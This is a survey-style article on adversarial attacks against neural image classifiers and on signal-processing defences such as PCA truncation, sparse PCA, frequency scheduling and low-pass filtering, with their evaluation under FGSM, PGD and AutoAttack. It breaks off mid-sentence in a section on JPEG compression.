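# Signal-processing preprocessing and regularisation as defences against adversarial attacks on neural classifiers

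## How adversarial attacks work and how resistance is measured

An adversarial attack on a neural classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. The weakness predates deep learning. Researchers demonstrated it in spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradient optimisation to produce such inputs for neural networks, according to the taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Many defences followed, and many of them failed against stronger attacks.

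Some of these defences use signal processing to sort, filter or compress the input before it reaches the classifier, aiming to remove the attacker's change. Others leave the input unchanged and add a penalty during training that controls where the network carries information. Neither "feature sorting" nor "information loading" is an established term. Here, feature sorting means ranking the components of an input by some criterion, such as frequency or variance, and then reordering, truncating or introducing them in that order. Information loading means using a training penalty or schedule to control how much information a representation carries, and in which components.

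### Loss, gradient and budget

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour channel, scaled between 0 and 1. It returns a score (a "logit") for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x when the true label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label.

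Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Attacks that do this using the derivative of the loss with respect to the image, called the input gradient or ∇ₓL, are gradient attacks. The input gradient has one entry for every number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises.

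The attacker's problem is then to choose a change δ that

maximises L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. It has meaning only once the norm, the measure of size that the double bars stand for, is specified.

The examples come from two small image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. *Order-Regularized Fourier Features for Spectral Bias and Adversarial Robustness* (Westerbeek, 2026) uses both because the digits consist mostly of broad, smooth structure, while the photographs add texture and background clutter.

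A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The L∞ norm of a change to the image is the largest change to any one number. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids. The L∞ budget lets an attacker change every number by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Changing every number by the full 8 steps gives an L2 norm of 0.0314 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. The L2 budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 numbers by a little over two steps each, or change a single number by half its range, far beyond the L∞ limit, if the rest stay the same.

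### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. An L∞ limit lets each input value change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so the attacker changes every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

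How much does the loss rise? If the loss is close to linear near x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ are the entries of the gradient. Put in δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) and each term becomes ε|gᵢ|. The total rise is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. No other change within the L∞ budget does better on a linear loss. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the general version: an attack bounded in one norm raises the loss, to first order, by ε times the gradient's size in the "dual" norm. The dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

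Suppose the loss gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has entries with an average absolute size of 0.01. The image has 3,072 values, so the gradient's L1 norm is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72. Shifting every value by 8/255 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about 30.72 × 8/255, or 0.96. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so this rise multiplies that probability by e^−0.96, or about 0.38. A probability of 90% falls to about 34%.

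Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the loss. If every gradient entry is exactly 0.01 in size and each input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical change in loss is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the attack produces. The attack is stronger only because it picks the right sign for each change. This also explains why a network can classify a visibly grainy image correctly and still fail on a change nobody can see.

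Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear argument to explain why adversarial inputs exist. FGSM is exact for a linear model, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate of a logistic regression classifying handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They predicted that the damage would grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this to the square root of that number, because standard initialisation makes the weights smaller as the number of dimensions grows. They proved the result for untrained networks and found in experiments that the growth persists after training, though stronger regularisation dampens it.

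The formula is exact only for infinitesimal changes. At real budgets the loss can curve, although the linear term dominated in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. The formula also shows where a defender can intervene. Filtering or truncating the input is meant to shrink the part of δ that reaches the network, while a training penalty can be used to shrink the gradient.

### Many steps: PGD

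Where the loss does curve, one big step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that FGSM was built for speed and was never meant to find the best attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

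Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget. For L∞, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. For L2, the attacker follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection scales any change longer than ε back to length ε.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate maxima with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is based on experiments with the networks they examined, and it depends on the gradients being informative. Some defences make the gradients uninformative without removing the inputs that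 fool the classifier, a failure known as gradient masking.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Once an attack is a maximisation, the obvious defence is to minimise what it achieves. Mądry and colleagues write this as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner problem is the attack and the outer one is training. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the network as it currently stands, and updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the new weights. This is adversarial training.

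Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut one MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the error rate at 86% or higher. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, networks trained only against FGSM overfit to its narrow range of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

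Adversarial training also takes around nine times the computation of ordinary training, according to *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026). It lowers clean accuracy too, which is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. These drawbacks are much of the appeal of a filter that needs little computation. Still, NIST lists adversarial training as one of only three approaches that have held up, alongside randomised smoothing and formal verification, so it is the natural benchmark for other defences.

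### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, weights, training data and any defence in place. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming full knowledge allows testing against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows next to nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and read the outputs, which are sometimes confidence scores and sometimes only labels. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. Black-box attackers can also use transfer, which means training a substitute network, attacking it with full knowledge, and sending the resulting inputs to the real target.

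Grey-box attacks cover everything between white-box and black-box. The grey-box case of most interest for preprocessing defences is an attacker who has the network's weights but does not know that a filter processes its input. A defence may withstand this attacker more because the attacker is unaware of the filter than because the filter is effective, so evaluators ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

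The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much measured robustness depends on the attacker, even when the perturbation budget is fixed at 8/255 in L∞.

| Attack | Network on which the attacker computes the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
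| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

Anyone who ran only the last of these would conclude that attacks barely touch this network.

### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the evaluator to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice flatters the defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed the choices. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed configuration:

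- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

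The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides one gap between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change it. This avoids a problem with cross-entropy, where multiplying by a large constant leaves every prediction the same but pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. The network then looks robust because the attack has no gradient to follow. On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while the full set of four attacks left 40.22%.

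Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not a definitive one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that it remains the standard tool of RobustBench.

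Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard classifiers whose input gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input. Standard attacks tend to fail on these classifiers even when the defence is no better. Many preprocessing defences therefore have no comparable leaderboard score, including rounding the pixel values, which makes the gradients generally zero, and adding fresh noise to each image, which makes the classifier random.

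### What a robust accuracy refers to

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Ideally, it would count only the inputs that no change within the budget could make the classifier mislabel, but computing that exactly is intractable for all but very small networks. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on this ideal figure, and a better attack can only lower that bound. This is also true of AutoAttack. Using a larger pool of attacks, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reduced the measured robust accuracy of one model for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5% at the same L2 budget.

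Robust accuracy should be reported with the attack used to measure it, because it can vary widely between attacks on the same network. Stalder and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network, with noise and a smoothing filter in front of it, against several attacks. Its accuracy was 58.5% under an L2 attack, 33.9% under FGSM and 18.9% under an attack that averages the gradient over repeated random runs.

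Reports of accuracy under attack should also state the norm. Scionis and colleagues tested a model trained against L∞ attacks and measured 66.5% accuracy at L∞ 8/255 and 64.2% at L2 0.5. Under an L1 budget of 12, which favours large changes to a few input values, the same model fell to 9.1%. Even within one norm, changing the budget can reverse which of two models is more accurate, since one model's accuracy may fall faster than the other's as ε grows. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences they tested moved by at least five places in the ranking.

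Measured resistance also depends on the dataset. Mądry and colleagues reported 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, even though the MNIST perturbation budget was 0.3, nearly ten times larger. MNIST is easier to defend because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, its pixels are almost all ink or no ink, and a shift of a quarter of the range leaves a digit legible. Colour photographs have no such margin, so a defence's success on MNIST may be due to the dataset.

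## Sorting features before classification

Feature sorting covers four operations, and an attacker's change fares differently under each:

- Reordering puts the components of every input into one fixed order and keeps all of them.
- Value sorting arranges each input's own numbers by size, so the order differs from image to image.
- Truncation ranks the components, keeps the top of the list and discards the rest.
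- Scheduled introduction ranks the components and lets the network see more of the list as training goes on.

Reordering and value sorting give no protection against an attacker who knows about them, as a few lines of algebra show. Truncation has produced measurable gains, mostly on small and simple images. A 2026 experiment with scheduled introduction found no clear benefit.

### Ranking by frequency or by variance

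Defenders seldom rank raw pixels. They first describe the image in other coordinates, usually Fourier coefficients or principal components. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform writes an image of H × W pixels as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each wave:

x̂(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/H + vn/W)).

Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of a wave and whose phase gives its position. The coefficient's distance from the centre of the spectrum, √(u² + v²), gives the wave's frequency. Low frequencies represent broad shapes, and high frequencies represent edges, texture and noise.

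Principal component analysis (PCA) computes the covariance matrix of the training images, uses its eigenvectors as new axes, and ranks the axes by how much the images vary along them. For simple images, a small share of the axes captures most of the variance. In *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks* (2022), Al-Najjar and Megyeri found that 103 of the 784 axes for MNIST account for 95% of the variance, and 281 account for 99%.

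PCA rotates the coordinate axes, and so does the Fourier transform, apart from a constant factor. Ranking features by frequency or variance therefore means rotating the axes and then reordering them.

### What a fixed reordering does

A fixed reordering multiplies the input x by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column. The first layer of a fully connected network computes Wx + b. If the network receives Px instead, it can use the weights WPᵀ, and

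(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx.

So for every network on the original images, there is a network on the reordered images with identical outputs. The attacker also has the same options as before, because the reordered perturbation Pδ contains the same numbers as δ and therefore has the same L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

Training might still lead to a different network, even though an identical one exists. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that it does not. They illustrate the argument with linear regression, where gradient descent with step size η updates the weights by

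w ← w − ηX(Xᵀw − y).

If the data X becomes UX and the starting weights w become Uw, where U is any rotation or permutation, then the weights after every training step are U times what they would have been with the original data, because UᵀU is the identity. The predictions are therefore the same throughout training. In a deep network, the same argument applies to each neuron in the first layer. For permutations, it covers both plain gradient descent and the Adam optimiser, provided that the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states the same result for stochastic gradient descent. Individual runs differ because their starting weights are random, but reordering the features does not change the distribution of outcomes.

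Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, measured the effect by applying the same random pixel permutation to every training and test image. The fully connected network (MLP) consisted of the last layers of the convolutional network (CNN). Fashion-MNIST is a set of clothing images in the MNIST format.

| Dataset | MLP, original | MLP, permuted | CNN, original | CNN, permuted |
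|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.0% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 88.9% | 57.3% |

The MLP's clean accuracy barely changed, but the CNN's fell by more than 30 points on CIFAR-10, to below the MLP's. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of neighbouring pixels and reuses the same weights at every position, so it cannot undo the permutation. When Ivan shuffled square patches instead of single pixels, the CNN lost considerable accuracy even with a four-by-four grid of patches.

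Li and colleagues constructed a task on which they proved that a convolutional network, which exploits this locality, needs only a constant number of training examples, while a fully connected network with Gaussian initialisation needs a number that grows with the square of the input dimension. Reordering the features removes this advantage without hindering the attacker, because the norm of the perturbation stays the same whichever network follows. A secret permutation is a different defence because it relies on the attacker not knowing the order. Ranking principal components also deprives a CNN of locality, because neighbours in the list have similar variances but need not be near each other in the image.

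### What a rotation does

The first layer can also undo a rotation R of the input, since (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx. Rotation preserves Euclidean length, so an L2 budget of 0.5 in pixels is still 0.5 in principal components.

Unlike the L2 norm, the L∞ norm can change under rotation. Brightening each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 uses the full L∞ budget. If one of the rotated axes measures overall brightness, the whole change falls on that axis and has size 1.74, which is its L2 norm and about 55 times the pixel limit. An evaluator who sets an L∞ limit of 8/255 on the rotated components would forbid this attack but permit others that break the pixel limit. L∞ results in pixels are therefore not comparable with those in Fourier or PCA coordinates. If an attacker alters the image itself, the rotation does not affect which changes are allowed.

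A rotation can alter the course of training. The result of Li and colleagues covers rotations for gradient descent from a Gaussian start, but not for Adam, which scales its step separately along each axis. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measures the difference in a matrix-fitting problem. Over the first 40 steps, Adam's weights agreed to within rounding error after a permutation and sign flip of the internal axes, but differed by as much as 91% of their size after a general rotation. With plain gradient descent, the weights agreed in both cases. The rotated runs did about as well as the others on average. Rotating the input before training with Adam may thus produce a different network, but there is no general reason to expect a more robust one.

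### Sorting the values within each image

Value sorting replaces an image with a list of its pixel values in increasing order. For example, if an attacker adds (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1) to three pixels (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), the sorted list goes from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.1, 0.6, 1.0), a change of (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1). The attack's entries are reordered but keep their values. As long as the attack is too small to make two pixel values swap ranks, sorting is a permutation chosen by the image, which preserves every ℓp norm of the attack. The gradient also passes through intact, so a gradient attack works as usual.

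Sorting can shrink a change that reverses the order of values. If an attacker changes the pair (0.50, 0.52) to (0.53, 0.49), each pixel moves by 0.03, but each entry in the sorted list moves by only 0.01. Ties and near-ties are common in real images because the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image share at most 256 brightness levels. But the attacker can instead push the pair apart to (0.47, 0.55), which changes the sorted values by the full 0.03. In fact, the attacker can produce any sorted list within the budget of the original sorted list by assigning each new value to the pixel that held that rank.

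Value sorting discards all information about where pixels are. The sorted list records only how many pixels have each brightness, so a photograph of a cat and the same pixels in random order become identical. Some networks with provable guarantees sort values between their layers because sorting never enlarges a change to its input, but they do not rely on sorting to remove the change.

### Truncation by numbers

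Suppose a defender rotates a CIFAR-10 image into ranked components and keeps 300 of the 3,072. Random noise has about the same energy along every axis, so about 300/3,072, or 9.8%, of its squared length survives, and its length falls to √0.098, or about 31%, of the original. An attack may not shrink at all, because an L2 attacker can build the whole change out of the 300 kept components.

Truncation can still help by removing directions in which the classifier was sensitive. One example is a linear classifier with score w·x, where the weight vector w has length 1 and is spread evenly over the 3,072 components, and the attack has an L2 budget of 0.5.

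| Situation | Largest change in the score |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.50 |
| Truncation, attacker unaware of it | 0.05 |
| Truncation, attacker uses only the kept components | 0.16 |
| Truncation, classifier retrained with weights of length 1 on the kept components | 0.50 |

The unaware attacker wastes most of the budget on components that the defender discards. The informed attacker uses the whole budget on the components that are kept, but the classifier responds only through the 31% of its weight vector that remains. Retraining can undo even this gain, because the new weights are all on components that the attacker can reach. Robustness then depends on the margin, meaning the distance between the score and the decision threshold, relative to the length of the weight vector. If the top components contain most of the difference between the classes, the margin can be preserved when the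 others are discarded.

A network without truncation could compute the same function by giving the low-ranked components zero weight. Against a fully informed attacker, truncating a fixed list of components therefore gives no protection that training alone could not. Truncation is useful because it prevents the network from learning to rely on low-variance components that help on clean images but fail under attack.

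Reducing the number of dimensions does not by itself explain the gain. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, but the attacker can still alter all 3,072 numbers of the image. Al-Najjar and Megyeri compared PCA with two other linear layers of the same width, one trained with the network and one random and frozen, in fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They attacked the networks using PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts, passing the gradient through the PCA step, with budgets of 10 in L1, 1 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. After ordinary training, PCA gave more robustness than either alternative in all three norms. The random layer had the same number of outputs as PCA, so the gain must come from which directions PCA keeps.

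Al-Najjar and Megyeri also found that robust accuracy peaks at a certain number of PCA components and is lower with more or fewer. The peak is clearest on Fashion-MNIST. With adversarial training against L∞ attacks, PCA still improved robust accuracy against L1 and L2 attacks, but robust accuracy against L∞ attacks was only comparable to the baseline.

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) reports that keeping 40 principal components cut the success rate of a white-box one-step attack on an MNIST network from 41.42% to 16.7%, at an L2 budget of 1. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes projecting the features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network onto their top principal components just before the final layer. As more components were kept, clean accuracy gradually recovered, while robust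 accuracy first rose and then fell.

*A Computationally Efficient Method for Defending Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks* (2019) describes PCA as weak against FGSM because it takes no account of the classification task. The objection to the ranking is sound. PCA does not use the labels, so it may rank components that are useless for telling classes apart above ones that are essential. The white-box gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST still stand, but there is reason to doubt that they carry over to photographs, where fine texture helps to identify the object. The same doubt applies to truncating a frequency list, which amounts to a low-pass filter and resembles JPEG compression.

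### Keeping the largest coefficients of each image

PCA truncation keeps the same components for every image. A sparsifying front end instead ranks each image's own coefficients by magnitude, keeps the K largest of N, sets the rest to zero and transforms back to pixels. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) works out how much this weakens an L∞ attack on a linear classifier.

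Their analysis assumes that K coefficients describe the clean image exactly, and that the attack is too small to change which K are the largest. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can change the coefficient of a basis function ψ by at most ε‖ψ‖₁. A kept coefficient could fall by that much while a discarded one rises by the same amount, so the same K coefficients are kept if the smallest of them exceeds 2ε times the largest L1 norm in the basis.

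Without the front end, the best attack is again the FGSM step, here ε·sign(w), which moves the score by ε‖w‖₁. Marzi and colleagues model the weights as independent random numbers with mean zero and average size μ, so this comes to about εNμ. They then consider two attackers:

- An attacker who knows w but ignores the front end still sends ε·sign(w). Only the part along the K kept basis functions gets through, and each of these contributes about εμ on average. The total is about εKμ, a reduction by a factor of K/N.
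- An attacker who knows the front end uses the sign of w's projection onto the kept functions. The effect is then at most of order K·polylog(N)/N of the original, where polylog(N) is some power of log N.

The bound for the informed attacker requires localised basis functions, each covering a small part of the image. Wavelets are localised, but principal components generally spread over the whole image. For such a basis, the same random-weight model gives a factor of roughly √(K/N), which is the 31% in the CIFAR-10 example. The logarithms also matter at realistic sizes, since log N is about 7 for N = 784.

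The experiment used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a wide margin, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Pixels were scaled from −1 to 1, and the attack budget was 0.25, an eighth of that range. The front end kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients.

| | No front end | Front end keeping 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attacker ignores the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
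| Attacker knows the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

Unlike many preprocessing defences, this one still works when the attacker uses its formula, although accuracy falls by about four points. But the setting is very favourable, because a digit is mostly blank background with a few strokes, so 2% of the coefficients can describe it, and the classifier has two classes and no hidden layers. The informed attack also assumes that the selection of coefficients stays fixed. When the front end kept a larger share, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one, because the condition for a stable selection no longer held. Marzi and colleagues acknowledge that iterative attacks would do better there, but they did not pursue them because they considered only small K to be of practical interest.

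Later work from the same laboratory, Bakiskan's *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), describes a front end that learns a basis in which coefficients fall into well-separated groups, so that rounding them removes most of the adversarial perturbation. This worked on simple image datasets, but such bases were harder to learn for complex ones. The group then moved to larger dictionaries of image patches, with an encoder that keeps only a few active elements.

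### Sparse PCA against PCA

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) tests whether the components themselves should be sparse. An ordinary principal component usually mixes nearly all pixels. Sparse PCA finds high-variance directions while limiting the sum of absolute weights, which drives most weights to zero. On MNIST, the sparse components kept about 5% of the weights, or roughly 39 of 784 pixels.

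They projected each image onto 100 to 200 components and trained a small network with two hidden layers on the result. Besides MNIST, they used the airplane and frog images from CIFAR-10, converted to greyscale. The attacks were FGSM, 40-step PGD, 20-step PGD with momentum, and Square Attack, the black-box search from AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was nearly the same for the two projections.

Under FGSM on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the network using ordinary PCA fell below 80% accuracy, while the network using sparse PCA stayed above 95%. At 0.2, sparse PCA still gave around 70%, and ordinary PCA was close to random guessing. The gap was wider under the two iterative attacks. Sparse PCA also did better on the airplane and frog images, though accuracies were lower for both methods. Keeping more components raised clean accuracy and slightly reduced robustness, more so for ordinary PCA. Sparse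 PCA kept a slight lead under the Square Attack, which is some evidence against gradient masking because that attack uses no gradients.

Theory accounts for part of the result. Let W be the projection and u the weights of a two-class linear classifier placed after it. An L∞ change of size ε can move the score by at most ε‖Wᵀu‖₁, so no attack within the budget can alter the prediction if the margin m(x) exceeds that amount. The certified radius of the image, the largest budget at which its prediction is provably safe, is

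ε*(x) = m(x) / ‖Wᵀu‖₁.

For L2 attacks, the denominator becomes ‖Wᵀu‖₂. These certificates are exact for linear classifiers. For the small networks in their experiments, Steunou and colleagues have only a looser bound, which multiplies the network's sensitivity by the projection's.

They argue that zeros in W shrink both denominators. This is convincing for L∞, because a component of Euclidean length 1 spread over 784 pixels can have an L1 norm of up to √784 = 28, while one confined to 39 pixels cannot exceed √39 ≈ 6.2. The argument is weaker for L2. In their formulation each component has length 1 under both methods, so setting some weights to zero makes the others larger, and sparsity alone gives no L2 advantage. The measurements fit this reading, since the gain was largest for L∞ attacks. On MNIST the two projections performed similarly under small L2 attacks and differed noticeably only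 as the budget grew. The L2 budgets reached only 0.20, whereas Al-Najjar and Megyeri used 1.0 on the same digits. Steunou and colleagues also point out that sparsity does not guarantee the margin in the numerator.

The study shows an advantage over ordinary PCA on digits and on an easy two-class problem, but it does not show that the defence is competitive. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept higher accuracy against attacks that were much stronger than FGSM and allowed larger perturbations.

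### Introducing frequencies in order during training

Neural networks tend to learn broad, low-frequency structure before fine detail. Westerbeek, in a bachelor thesis at Leiden University dated July 2026, asked whether enforcing that order would make a classifier more robust. The model takes the Fourier transform of an image, sets every coefficient outside a radius r to zero, and passes the magnitudes of the rest to a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. The radius grows over T = 20 epochs (passes through the training data), with t counting from 0 to 19:

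r(t) = round( r_min + (t / (T − 1)) · (r_max − r_min) ).

The radius runs from 2 to 14 on MNIST and from 2 to 16 on CIFAR-10, and testing uses the final radius. The four baselines were a logistic regression on pixels, a logistic regression on all the Fourier magnitudes, an MLP with one hidden layer, and a small CNN. None had adversarial training. Westerbeek attacked each model with FGSM and PGD at budgets from 0.05 to 0.30. Most of the results are presented as curves, so the table gives the figures stated in the text.

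| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM at 0.05 | MNIST, PGD at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 69.12% | 98.92% | 93.54% | 90.60% |
| MLP | 49.23% | 98.06% | 47.05% | 40.80% |
| Logistic regression, pixels | 39.25% | 92.81% | 22.08% | curve only |
| Logistic regression, all frequencies | 35.51% | 84.04% | well below 22% | curve only |
| Logistic regression, ordered frequencies | 42.19% | 83.26% | well below 22% | 6.16% |

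On CIFAR-10, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero under both attacks at a perturbation budget of 0.05, which is about 13/255 and larger than the usual 8/255. On MNIST, the ordered model was slightly more accurate than the unordered Fourier model at some FGSM budgets, but far less accurate than the CNN throughout. Westerbeek concludes that the ordering gave no clear robustness advantage.

The schedule improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly seven points over the unordered Fourier model. It also left smaller weights on high frequencies, with an average of 0.0101 in the highest band on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0182 without the schedule. Westerbeek interprets this as the model relying on different frequencies, but much of the difference may reflect how little training those weights received. The outermost ring of frequencies enters only in the last of the 20 epochs, and frequencies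 beyond the final radius never enter. On MNIST, the weights in the highest band apparently hardly changed during training. They averaged 0.0180, while the default starting weights in PyTorch, the software used, average 0.0179 for a layer with 784 inputs.

The experiment's design limits what the negative result can show. By the end of training, the radius includes about 78% of the coefficients and leaves out only the corners of the spectrum, so an attacker at test time faces a model with most of its high frequencies available. The experiment therefore tests whether the order of learning has a lasting benefit, but provides little evidence on whether removing high frequencies would help. No baseline kept the final radius fixed from the start, so even the gain in clean accuracy could come from dropping the corners.

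The model is also a weak test of the idea. It discards phase, and with it much of the information about where things are in the image. It is linear, so it has no hidden layers in which early exposure to broad shapes could influence the features learned later. Westerbeek chose a simple design to isolate the effect of the ordering, and ran each model once.

The attacks on the Fourier models are even harder to interpret because they altered the magnitudes directly instead of the pixels. Under the thesis's formula for the transform, changing all 784 magnitudes of a digit by 0.05 while keeping the phases changes the image by a Euclidean length of 0.05, whereas changing every pixel by 0.05 changes it by 1.4. The same nominal budget therefore allows a change 28 times as large in the pixel models. An attack on magnitudes can also produce combinations that no real image has. For the pixel models,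 PGD took ten steps of 0.01 and could not move any value by more than 0.10, so the curves understate the attack for budgets above 0.10. The next steps Westerbeek lists are attacking in pixel space, including phase, and replacing the linear classifier with a neural network.

The thesis comes closest to testing feature sorting and information loading together. It ranks components by frequency and uses a schedule to control when the classifier can use them. However, its classifier is a logistic regression on fixed features, so there is no learned representation to penalise. No published experiment appears to have combined ranked inputs with such a penalty, or with an ordered internal representation, and then attacked the resulting network.

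## Filtering, compressing and adding noise to the input

Frequency truncation becomes a low-pass filter when the defender turns the remaining coefficients back into an image. Because the classifier then receives ordinary pixels, a convolutional network can still use locality, and the defender can put the filter in front of an existing network without retraining it. JPEG compression, bilateral filtering and added Gaussian noise also produce ordinary pixels and so have the same advantages, though each lets different changes through.

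### Low-pass filters

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the ideal low-pass filter, as Westerbeek did, and cuts off the spectrum sharply at a radius of B/2.

For a CIFAR-10 image and a bandwidth B of 16, the circle contains about a fifth of the coefficients, so random noise loses about four fifths of its energy, or a little over half its length. A fine checkerboard perturbation disappears, while a broad, smooth brightening passes almost intact. The image also loses fine texture and sharp edges, and the abrupt cut-off leaves faint ripples beside the edges. A Gaussian blur fades the higher frequencies out gradually, which avoids the ripples but lets more of a mid-frequency perturbation through.

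Chen and colleagues attacked ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and then filtered the adversarial images. Accuracy was 0% without a filter. As they narrowed the filter, accuracy rose to around 40%, then fell as the filter removed information the network used to recognise the object. They computed the attacks on the unfiltered network, so the 40% applies only to an attacker who does not know about the filter.

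### JPEG

JPEG first converts an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, often storing the colour at lower resolution. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. In one dimension, for N values, the transform is

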